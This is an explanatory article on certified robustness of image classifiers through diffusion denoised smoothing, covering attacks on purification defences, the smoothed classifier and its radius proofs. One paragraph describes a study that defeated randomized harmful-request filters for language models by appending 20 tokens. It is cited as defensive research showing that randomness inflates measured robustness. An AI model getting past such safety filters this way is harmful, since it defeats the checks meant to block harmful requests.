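# Smoothed classifiers built from diffusion denoisers, and the proofs that no adversarial example lies nearby

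## Adversarial examples, neighbourhoods and denoisers

Diffusion denoised smoothing builds an image classifier whose answer provably stays the same when someone alters the image slightly. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, cleans each copy with a diffusion model (the kind of neural network behind many image generators), classifies the cleaned copies and averages the answers. The method addresses a weakness that researchers have documented since 2013. A network that labels photographs accurately will often mislabel one after a change too small for a person to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same suite of attacks against every entry, lists an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, but 0.00% when the attacks may move each image by a distance of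 0.5.

### What a distance of 0.5 means

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The image is therefore a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a change to it is a list δ of 3,072 numbers. The ℓ2 norm measures the length of that change in the ordinary Euclidean way:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

The neighbourhood of x with radius r is the ball of all inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r. An adversarial example is an input in the neighbourhood of a correctly classified x that the classifier labels differently. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that this definition assumes the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, so the original label is still correct.

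An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change a single colour value by half the scale, or 127 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the same budget changes each by 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, a little over two steps. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for a budget of 1.0, which can change ten pixels by 80 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. A budget of 0.5 allows changes half as large. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so spreading 0.5 evenly changes each by only a third of a step.

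The lowest noise level in most smoothing experiments is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on every value. It moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 14, which is 28 times the attacker's budget.

The ball only approximates the set of images that look the same as the original. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.02, about five steps on the 255-step pixel scale, is hard to see, yet it moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.1, well outside the ball of radius 0.5. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) criticises certified defences in general because their proofs miss changes that exceed the proven distance but that nobody would notice. This criticism is correct and applies to any proof about an ℓ2 ball, though such a proof can still rule out adversarial examples inside the ball.

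### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The question to settle is this: does an adversarial example exist within distance r of x?

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the point back into the ball around the original input if it has left, and repeats. If the search reaches a mislabelled point, that point proves that the ball contains an adversarial example. If it doesn't, the search has checked perhaps a few hundred points, and the rest of the ball remains unchecked.

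The ball of radius 0.5 around an image contains many other images. In 8-bit steps, this radius allows squared changes that add up to 127.5² ≈ 16,256. Changing each of the 3,072 values by up to two steps in either direction uses at most 3,072 × 4 = 12,288 of that. The ball therefore holds at least 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, provided no value in the original image is too close to either end of the scale to change by two steps.

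DiffPure, a defence that Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, showed how many adversarial examples an attack can miss. It adds noise to an input once, removes the noise with a diffusion model in many small steps and classifies the result. An attacker needs the gradient through all those steps, which takes an impractical amount of memory, so the first evaluation approximated it with a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead attacked through a shorter denoising run that they could differentiate directly. On CIFAR-10, under a different limit, the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every value move by up to 8/255, the share of images that the same defence still labelled correctly fell from 74.38% to 46.84%.

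Measured robust accuracy was 71.29% in the original evaluation and 51.13% under Lee and Kim's recommended procedure. The attack in *ADBM* (2024), which uses the full gradient and averages it over many random draws, lowered it to 45.83%. Kassis and colleagues then pushed diffusion-based purification below 17.19%, though part of that drop comes from a stricter count, under which an attack succeeds if any one of several random purifications of the image leads to a wrong label.

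Defences that use randomness are especially likely to look more robust than they are, because noise makes adversarial examples harder to find without necessarily removing them. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked filters that randomly alter parts of a request before checking whether it is harmful. They let the attacker append 20 tokens (word fragments), enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The filters should have failed nearly always, but their measured robustness stayed above 60%.

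A classifier's true robust accuracy at r is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within r. An attack gives an upper bound on this share, and a better attack can only lower that bound. A proof gives a lower bound.

For a simple enough classifier the proof takes one line. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x + b and chooses between two labels by its sign. If the score at x is positive, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the score at x + δ is at least

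w·x + b − ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂,

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ < (w·x + b)/‖w‖₂. With a score of 1.2 and ‖w‖₂ = 2, no adversarial example lies closer than 0.6. The inequality holds for every δ at once, so the size of the ball no longer matters.

Deep networks have no such formula for the robust radius, the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example. *MACER* (2020) notes that computing this radius for a deep network is NP-hard in a related norm and very likely in ℓ2 as well. Exact methods determine whether a ball around x contains an adversarial example, but Cohen and colleagues found in 2019 that none had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either prove that the ball contains no adversarial example or give no answer. They scale better because they may give no answer even when the ball contains none. Smoothing is conservative in this sense. Its certified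 radius, a distance within which the answer provably cannot change, is never more than the robust radius and is often less. The proofs also assume exact real numbers, while computers round, so the radius a program computes may be unsound even when the radius in the theorem is sound. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) therefore distinguishes the two.

### Soft classifiers, hard classifiers and certified accuracy

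The linear proof worked because the score changes at a limited rate, but a label has no such limit because it jumps from one class to another. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes soft classifiers from hard ones. A soft classifier F gives an image a probability for each class, and the corresponding hard classifier returns only the most probable class. If F gives an image 0.48 for cat and 0.46 for dog, a tiny change to the image might swap these probabilities. The soft output would barely change, but the label would change from cat to dog, and the original label alone would not show that the boundary was close. If one can bound how fast the probabilities change, one can convert the gap between the top two into a distance within which the label cannot change.

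To compare defences, researchers report certified accuracy at r, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a classifier labels four of five images correctly, with certified radii of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and mislabels the fifth with a radius of 0.8. Its certified accuracy is 80% at r = 0 and 40% at r = 0.5. The fifth image never counts, because its radius only proves that the classifier gives the same wrong label to every image within that distance.

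A classifier's certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius r grows, and in practice it falls steeply. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at r = 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, even though they chose the best noise level for each radius.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best accuracy under attack of 87.28%, for a network with 95.51% accuracy on unaltered images. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a certified accuracy of 70.7% for a different classifier at the same distance. These two numbers alone are not enough to determine which classifier is more robust, or how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

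### Diffusion models as denoisers

Smoothing averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, but a classifier trained on clean photographs is generally inaccurate on noisy ones. One remedy is to first pass each noisy copy through a denoiser D, a function that takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. Diffusion models contain a very good denoiser.

A diffusion model starts from a process that destroys images. At each step t the process shrinks the image a little and adds a little Gaussian noise, with a variance β_t fixed in advance. The steps combine neatly. After two of them the noise has variance (1 − β₂)β₁ + β₂, which equals 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂), and the pattern continues. If ᾱ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, one can jump straight to that step:

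x_t = √ᾱ·x + √(1−ᾱ)·ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and x is the image with its pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1. ᾱ is the share of signal variance left, which shrinks with each step. In a common schedule of 1,000 steps, which Lee and Kim use, ᾱ is about 0.99 after 30 steps, about 0.4 after 300, and close to 0 after the last.

Training goes as follows. Pick a clean image, a step t and some noise ε, and compute x_t from the formula. Give the network x_t and t, and nothing else. The network outputs a prediction ε_θ(x_t, t) of the noise, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². To generate a new picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the network over and over, removing a little each time. Denoising a given picture needs only one call, because the noising formula can be solved for x:

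x̂ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ

This is the one-step estimate of the clean image. If the predicted noise were exact, x̂ would equal x. Otherwise the error in the predicted noise is multiplied by √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ) in the image, which is 0.5 when ᾱ = 0.8 and 2 when ᾱ = 0.2. This multiplier is constant at any given step, so training the network to predict the noise amounts to training it to predict the clean image under squared error.

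Squared error has a consequence that matters later. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image z, some more probably than others, and the network has to return a single estimate a for all of them. Let m be their average, weighted by probability given z. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

E[‖x − a‖² | z] = E[‖x − m‖² | z] + ‖m − a‖²

The cross term is zero because x − m averages to zero. The first part is the spread of the candidates around their average, which does not depend on a. The second part is zero exactly when a = m. An ideal one-step denoiser therefore returns m, the posterior mean.

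Suppose a pixel's clean value is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and noise with standard deviation 0.2 has produced a reading of 0.6. By Bayes' rule the clean value was 0.8 with probability 0.82 and 0.2 with probability 0.18, so the posterior mean is 0.69. No clean pixel has that value, but it is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error, 0.054 compared with 0.066 for answering 0.8. In whole images the same averaging looks like blur, and Carlini and colleagues describe their one-step reconstructions from heavy noise as mostly faithful but blurry.

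A real network approximates this ideal. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance between its one-step estimate and the posterior mean is at most a constant times the network's training loss at that input. Because of the spread term, that loss stays above zero wherever several clean images fit the noisy one, so the bound is above zero there even for a perfect network, whose estimate equals the posterior mean.

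Carlini and colleagues set out to show that a diffusion model and a classifier, both publicly available and combined without any retraining, reach state-of-the-art certified accuracy under an existing smoothing theorem. Zhang and colleagues wanted to prove that a denoised input lands, with high probability, within a bounded distance of the original image, and to use this to certify larger radii. Chen and colleagues made a classifier from the diffusion model itself, with no separate classifier. They set out to bound how fast its output can change with the input, and to derive certified radii from that bound.

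## The smoothed classifier as an expected output

The smoothed classifier g turns an image x into a list of class probabilities by averaging over random noise:

g(x) = E[F(D(x + σε))]

In this formula ε is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each colour value of the image, and the noise level σ is the same for every image. The denoiser D cleans the noisy copy x + σε, the soft classifier F gives the cleaned copy a probability for each class, and E is the average over draws of ε. Each class is averaged separately, so if F gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on half of the draws and 0.5 on the other half, g gives "cat" 0.7. F's probabilities add up to one on every draw, so g's do too. The defence returns the class with the highest probability in g(x).

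With f(z) = F(D(z)) as the base classifier, the average is an integral:

g(x) = ∫ f(z) φ_σ(z − x) dz

where φ_σ is the density of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The image x appears only as the centre of this bell curve. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the bell curve moves by δ and f stays as it was. The proof that g is stable needs only this and the fact that f's outputs lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues accordingly state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function", so D and F may be networks of any size, and D may draw random numbers of its own. For the same reason the certificate survives when someone puts a denoiser in front of a classifier, a point that also appears in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

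The denoiser has to count as part of f for this to work. Averaging F over the cleaned copy D(x + σε) gives the same number, but the distribution of cleaned copies has no known formula and its shape changes with x, so moving x no longer simply shifts the distribution.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly when f is a neural network, so a program estimates g(x) by averaging the outputs of f on n noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues' program abstains when the results for the two leading classes are too close to tell which is ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

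### Averaging probabilities and counting votes

Cohen and colleagues define smoothing by a vote. Each noisy copy votes for its top class, and the class with the most votes wins. This is also an expected output. Replace F's list of probabilities by a one-hot list, which has a 1 for the top class and a 0 for every other class. The average of many zeros and ones is the share of ones, so the entry for class c becomes

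E[1 if the top class is c, otherwise 0] = P(the top class is c),

which is the share of votes for c. The integral is the same as before, with a different f inside it.

Averaging F's probabilities and taking a majority vote over its labels can return different labels. Suppose F gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on three noisy copies, and gives "dog" the remaining probability each time. The average for "cat" is 0.57, so averaging returns "cat", while voting returns "dog" by two to one. If F gives "cat" 0.7 on every copy, both methods return "cat", but the average is 0.7 and the vote share is 1.

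A single parameter, β, connects the two versions. Networks compute a raw score u_c for each class and turn the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(βu_c). With two classes whose scores differ by 0.2, the leading class gets a probability of 0.55 at β = 1, 0.96 at β = 16 and practically 1 at β = 100. As β grows, the averaged probabilities approach the vote shares. *MACER* proves that the formula for the certified radius still holds when the averaged probability replaces the vote share.

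In practice, people choose between them for two reasons, the first being training. An estimated vote share is a count, which does not change when the image or the network's weights change slightly, so it gives no gradient. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore searched for adversarial examples against the averaged probabilities, trained on those examples, and then certified the voting version.

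The other reason is the number of samples. Each vote is 0 or 1, so the vote count follows a binomial distribution, which has exact confidence intervals. Averaged probabilities need a more general inequality. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) use one that subtracts a smaller safety margin when the outputs vary less. With 10,000 copies, an average of 0.9 and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, votes have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the exact interval subtracts about 0.01. For probabilities with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is only about 0.006. Whether this helps depends on F, because an F that gives its chosen class only moderate probability can have a vote share near 1 and an average of only 0.7.

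Nothing in the construction requires images or Gaussian noise. The general form is

g(x) = E over p(z|x) of f(z),

where p(z|x) is any rule for drawing a random z from x. For images with Gaussian noise, p(z|x) is the bell curve around x. In the randomised filters for language models that Chen and colleagues attacked, x is the user's request, z its altered copy and f the detector, which outputs 1 for a harmful request. To certify g one then asks how small its value can become at any permitted change of x, given its value at x itself.

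### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an "image" is a single number, the data are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise level is σ = 0.5. The classifier F outputs "+1" for inputs between 0.7 and 1.3 and "−1" for everything else, so it makes no mistakes on clean data.

Without a denoiser, adding noise to x = 1 gives z = 1 + 0.5ε. F outputs "+1" when ε lies between −0.6 and 0.6, which happens with probability 0.45. The majority vote is therefore "−1", so smoothing makes a perfect classifier wrong about half of the data.

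The ideal denoiser returns the posterior mean. By Bayes' rule the probability that z came from +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2z/σ²)). The posterior mean is this probability minus its complement, which simplifies to

D(z) = tanh(z/σ²) = tanh(4z).

*Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) derives a more general formula for two Gaussian clusters, which reduces to this one as each cluster shrinks to a point. The denoised value never exceeds 1, so F outputs "+1" whenever tanh(4z) is at least 0.7, which means z ≥ 0.217. At x = 1, there is a 0.94 probability that the denoiser maps the noisy reading z into the narrow range where F is correct.

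At x = −1, the denoiser lowers the probability of a right answer from 0.9997 to 0.993, because the new threshold, 0.217, is closer to −1 than the old threshold, 0.7.

The base classifier jumps from "−1" to "+1" at x = 0.217. The smoothed classifier g assigns "+1" the probability Φ((x − 0.217)/0.5), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Between x = 0.21 and x = 0.22, this probability rises only from 0.495 to 0.503.

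### What else could pass for g

Three other classifiers use the same parts as g and are easy to mistake for it. A small defect in F makes the differences visible. Suppose F also answers "−1" for inputs between 0.92 and 0.94, the kind of small region of wrong answers that an attacker looks for. The table compares g with the other three at two inputs.

| Classifier | x = 1 | x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
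| Base classifier F(D(x)), no noise | "+1" | "−1" (denoised value 0.922) |
| One random pass, F(D(x + σε)) | "+1" with probability 0.93 | "+1" with probability 0.61 |
| Smoothed classifier g | 0.93, so "+1" | 0.61, so "+1" |
| F applied to the average denoised value | "−1" (average 0.93) | "−1" (average 0.54) |

The base classifier adds no noise, so it has all the defects of F. At x = 0.4 the denoised value falls into the pocket, and its answer flips. The pocket lowers g there only from 0.64 to 0.61, because 3% of the noisy copies land in it.

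A single pass adds noise to the input once, then denoises and classifies the result. DiffPure works this way, and Carlini and colleagues write the single pass as a subroutine that their smoothed classifier calls many times. A single pass returns each class with the probability used to define g, but its answer is random. A proof about g limits how often a single pass can be wrong, and near the edge of the certified radius that limit is close to one half. At x = 0.4, a single pass is wrong 39% of the time although g is right. An attacker who can submit that input three times gets at least one wrong answer with probability 0.77.

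Applying F once to the average denoised value, E[D(x + σε)], can give a different result from averaging F's outputs over the denoised copies, because F is not linear. At x = 1 the average is 0.93, which is inside the pocket, so F misclassifies it even though it classifies 93% of the individual copies correctly.

The smoothing argument also gives no certificate for F applied to the average. It limits how fast an average of bounded numbers can change when the bell curve shifts. Each pixel of the average denoised image is such an average, so the image changes slowly. But F then acts on that image outside the average, and the argument does not limit how fast F's answer changes. That would require a Lipschitz constant for F, the most its output can change per unit of distance. Delattre and colleagues note that computing this constant is NP-hard for common neural networks, and Cohen and colleagues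 describe the computable bounds as very loose for expressive ones.

Confusing the two classifiers gives false certificates, even without the pocket. Starting from x = 1, g outputs "+1" until x falls to 0.217, a distance of 0.78. F applied to the average denoised value switches to "−1" at about x = 0.57, a distance of 0.43. Using g's radius of 0.78 for this second classifier would therefore certify points that it labels "−1".

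Saremi and Srivastava consider a case where the vote always matches the label of the average cleaned copy. The data are Gaussian, and a linear classifier votes by the sign of w·x + b. The ideal denoiser then multiplies every input by a constant between 0 and 1, so the cleaned copies form a Gaussian cloud around their average. Because the classifier's boundary is straight, more than half of the cloud lies on the same side as its centre. This argument doesn't apply to image classifiers, whose boundaries aren't straight.

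The order of the logarithm and the average also matters when attacking g. An attack should maximize −log E[F], where F is the probability of the right class on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues had instead tried maximizing the average of −log F and found it ineffective. If the right class gets 0.99 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another, −log of the average is 0.69, while the average of −log is 2.31, almost all of it from the copy that is already wrong. Salman and colleagues maximized −log E[F] in their 2019 work, and the resulting adversarial examples improved both their attacks and their training.

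### From noise-trained classifiers to learned denoisers

Lecuyer and colleagues first used smoothing as a provable defence, which they called PixelDP. Their proof came from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random computation reveals about its input. Li and colleagues proved a larger radius in 2018. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues introduced the name randomized smoothing and proved the largest radius that can be derived from the class probabilities alone.

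All three groups had to deal with noisy photographs that look nothing like the ones used to train classifiers, because a Gaussian cloud in high dimensions puts almost no weight near its centre. Cohen and colleagues, following Lecuyer and colleagues, trained the classifier on noisy images, which required a new classifier for every noise level.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept the classifier and trained a denoiser to go in front of it. They point out that the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise the defender adds, whose distribution the defender knows exactly, and not the attacker's perturbation, which may be very hard to find.

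They trained a separate denoiser for each σ and compared two training objectives. One was squared error, the usual objective for image denoising. The other, the stability objective, rewarded the denoiser when the classifier gave the cleaned copy the same label as the original image. The stability objective worked better on CIFAR-10, where they had enough compute to train with it from scratch. It normally requires gradients through the classifier, so for classifiers they could only query, they trained against substitute networks, and the denoisers still worked. They used this method to build provably robust versions of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

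Saremi and Srivastava worked on the same idea in the same year from the side of statistics. The posterior mean under Gaussian noise satisfies

D(z) = z + σ² ∇log p_σ(z),

where p_σ is the density of noisy images. The gradient of the log density, called the score, points towards places where noisy images are more common. In the one-dimensional example a reading of z = 0.6 has a score of 1.53, so D(0.6) = 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.53 = 0.98. Saremi and Srivastava trained a network to represent p_σ, took its gradient as the denoiser and smoothed the result. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, a version with adversarial training reached a provable accuracy of at least 95% at radius 1.0.

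*Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* (Lee, ICLR 2021 workshop) used a score network, the kind of model from which image generators were then being developed. The network learns the score at many noise levels, so it replaces the whole set of custom denoisers. It is closely related to a diffusion model, whose noise prediction equals −σ times the score. Carlini and colleagues credit Lee's paper as the first study of diffusion models for randomized smoothing, though Saremi and Srivastava had already smoothed a classifier whose inputs were denoised with a learned score.

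The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, using two standard networks as classifiers, ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Lee's figures are for the one-step denoiser. The figures for noise training come from Salman, Sun and colleagues and are slightly higher than those in the original ImageNet results.

| Method | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 1.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.5 |
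|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 52 | 39 | 29 | 45 | 21 | 13 |
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Custom denoiser, access to gradients (Salman and colleagues) | 33 | 14 | 6 | 41 | 19 | 13 |
| One score network (Lee) | 41 | 24 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 6 |

On ImageNet, Lee's single network beat the custom denoisers at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the two were about equal up to a radius of 1.0, and the custom denoisers were better at larger radii. At radius 0.5, neither matched a classifier trained on noise. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion models available to Lee were not yet good enough.

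### A perfect classifier that averaging ruins

The theorem guarantees that g's answer is stable, but not that it is right. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, show how wrong a stable answer can be. Their data are points spread evenly over two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Points in the left disc have the label −1 and points in the right disc +1. The classifier answers "−1" inside the left disc and "+1" everywhere else, including the empty space around the discs, so it makes no mistakes on the data.

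If this classifier is smoothed without a denoiser, the centre of the left disc is the point whose noisy copies are most likely to be labelled −1. A noisy copy of the centre stays inside the disc with probability 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)), which is 0.86 at σ = 0.5 and 0.39 at σ = 1. When σ is above 1/√(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.85, this probability is below one half, so g returns +1 at every point of the plane and mislabels half of the data. Głuch and Urbanke state the result for σ of at least 1.48, which is sufficient but higher than necessary.

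A classifier that always answers "+1" is perfectly stable, so the half of the data it labels correctly would get certified radii. Even at a moderate noise level of σ = 0.5, g mislabels every point of the left disc more than about 0.86 from its centre. These points make up 13% of all the data.

The cause is how the classifier labels empty space. A classifier that instead splits the plane down the middle between the discs is also perfect, and it stays perfect after smoothing at any noise level, because smoothing never changes the labels of a linear classifier. Both have the same accuracy on clean data before smoothing, so that accuracy doesn't predict which one will stay accurate afterward.

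An ideal denoiser for these data fixes the first classifier at σ = 0.5. The average of points in a disc lies inside the disc, so the denoiser maps any noisy copy whose first coordinate is below −0.5 into the left disc. Every point of the left disc is then classified correctly with probability at least 0.84, and every point of the right disc with probability at least 0.97. Even with the denoiser, very strong noise causes errors, because the denoiser's estimate drifts towards the midpoint between the discs, which the classifier labels +1. If each disc is treated as a point at its centre, the left disc is misclassified once σ reaches about 2.7, compared with 0.85 without a denoiser.

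Głuch and Urbanke considered their own remedy, averaging the classifier's answers only over places where data occur, weighted by how common the data are there. They then built a d-dimensional example where it fails. A small, dense cluster of data sits at the centre of a sphere, and a huge number of sparse clusters with the same label sit on its surface. The original classifier is wrong only on the dense cluster, which holds at most a fraction e^(−0.01d) of the data. Because the dense cluster outweighs everything else in the average for each sparse cluster, the smoothed classifier mislabels at least 25% of the data.

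## Why no adversarial example can lie within the certified radius

The smoothed classifier g averages the base classifier f over a bell curve centered on the image x. Moving x only shifts the curve, so a short move changes the average only a little, however erratic f is. Two bounds limit exactly how much it can change. Salman and colleagues published both in 2019 as a shorter way to prove the radius that Cohen and colleagues had already proved. The proofs treat one class at a time. For a class A, f_A(z) is the value between 0 and 1 that f gives A on a noisy image z, and g_A(x) is the average of f_A over noisy copies of x. The proofs hold whether f_A is a probability or a vote of 0 or 1.

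### A slope limit that holds for any base classifier

If f_A is a vote, it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. But x appears in the average only inside the Gaussian density, so one can differentiate the density instead:

∇g_A(x) = ∫ f_A(z) ((z − x)/σ²) φ_σ(z − x) dz = (1/σ) E[f_A(x + σε) ε]

The slope in the direction of a unit vector u is the dot product of u with the gradient, which equals (1/σ) E[f_A s], where s = u·ε is a standard Gaussian number. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise ε has 3,072 dimensions, but only its component along u multiplies f_A.

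Since s averages to zero, subtracting ½ from f_A leaves E[f_A s] unchanged. The difference f_A − ½ lies between −½ and ½, so its product with s is never more than |s|/2. The average of |s| is √(2/π), about 0.80. Therefore

u·∇g_A(x) ≤ (1/2σ)·√(2/π) = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ.

This is a Lipschitz constant for g_A that holds for every f. Salman and colleagues give a constant twice as large because they use only that f_A is at most 1 and do not subtract ½.

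Let p_A and p_B be the values of g at x for the leading class and the runner-up. If an attacker moves the image by δ, A loses at most 0.40‖δ‖/σ and B gains at most the same amount. The label therefore cannot change while

‖δ‖ < (σ√(2π)/2)(p_A − p_B).

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this distance is 0.31. Chen and colleagues call this result the weak law of randomized smoothing and point out that it can never certify a radius larger than 1.253σ, because the gap between two probabilities is at most 1. The calculation assumes that g falls at the steepest possible rate all the way from x to the attacker's image.

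### A slope limit that shrinks as g approaches 1

g_A cannot fall that fast where its value is 0.99. A steep slope requires f_A to be high on one side of x and low on the other, but an f_A that averages 0.99 can be low on only a small fraction of the noisy inputs.

To make this exact, fix the average of f_A at p and look for the f_A with the largest E[f_A s]. The best choice puts the value 1 where s is largest. Let h equal 1 when s ≥ t and 0 otherwise, with t = −Φ⁻¹(p), so that h also averages p. Now consider the product (h − f_A)(s − t). Where s ≥ t, h is 1 and neither factor is negative. Where s < t, h is 0 and neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, and taking its average gives

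E[(h − f_A)s] ≥ t·E[h − f_A] = 0.

So no f_A gives a steeper slope than h. E[hs] is the integral of sφ(s) from t upwards, where φ is the standard Gaussian density, and it equals φ(t) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Wherever g_A has the value p, its slope is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. This bound falls from 0.40/σ at p = ½, where it matches the weak law, to 0.027/σ at p = 0.99, a fifteenth as much.

The limit becomes a constant on a stretched scale. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes 1 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Its derivative at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule

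u·∇Φ⁻¹(g_A(x)) = u·∇g_A(x) / φ(Φ⁻¹(g_A(x))) ≤ 1/σ.

The function Φ⁻¹(g_A) therefore has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, a result Chen and colleagues call the strong law. If g_A is 0 or 1 at any point, f_A is constant almost everywhere, so moving the input does not change g_A.

After a move of δ, the strong law gives

Φ⁻¹(g_A(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ

Φ⁻¹(g_B(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ

Class A stays ahead as long as the right-hand side for A exceeds the right-hand side for B, which means ‖δ‖ < R with

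R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Every other class starts with a probability no higher than B's, so none can overtake A at a smaller perturbation. If only p_A is known, p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and using this bound simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The table compares the two laws at σ = 0.25 with p_B = 1 − p_A.

| p_A | Steepest possible slope of g_A at x | Radius, weak law | Radius, strong law |
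|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.55 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.013 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

When p_A is only slightly above 1/2, the weak and strong laws give nearly the same certified radius. As p_A rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the radius from the weak law barely grows, while the radius from the strong law grows by about a third.

### The worst base classifier is a half-space

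Cohen and colleagues derived the same R by a different argument, which also identifies the worst-case base classifier. They assumed only that f_A has average p over noisy copies of x, and worked out how low its average over noisy copies of x + δ could be.

A noisy image z has one density when the noise is centred on x and another when it is centred on x + δ. The ratio of the new density to the old one is

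r(z) = exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

The average at x + δ is lowest if f_A is 1 on the images with the smallest ratio, because those count for much at x and for little at x + δ. The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x) and grows with it. The images with the smallest ratio therefore fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ:

δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p)

This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 for statistical tests that decide which of two distributions a sample came from. The proof resembles the one for the slope. Let h be 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside, and let τ be the ratio on its boundary. Inside, r is at most τ and f_A − h is at most 0. Outside, r exceeds τ and f_A − h is at least 0. The product (f_A − h)(r − τ) is never negative, so averaging over noisy copies of x gives

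E[(f_A − h)r] ≥ τ·E[f_A − h] = 0.

Weighting by r turns an average at x into an average at x + δ. So g_A(x + δ) is at least the share of the half-space there, which is

g_A(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives the strong law again. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, an attacker who moves the image by 0.5 leaves class A with a probability of at least Φ(2.33 − 2) = 0.63, which is still a majority. The weak law guarantees only 0.19 at that distance.

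According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Li and colleagues derived their earlier, smaller radius from Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) restates Li and colleagues' bound. For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the bound gives a radius of about 0.48, compared with 0.31 from the weak law and 0.58 from the strong law.

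### Nothing larger follows from p_A and p_B

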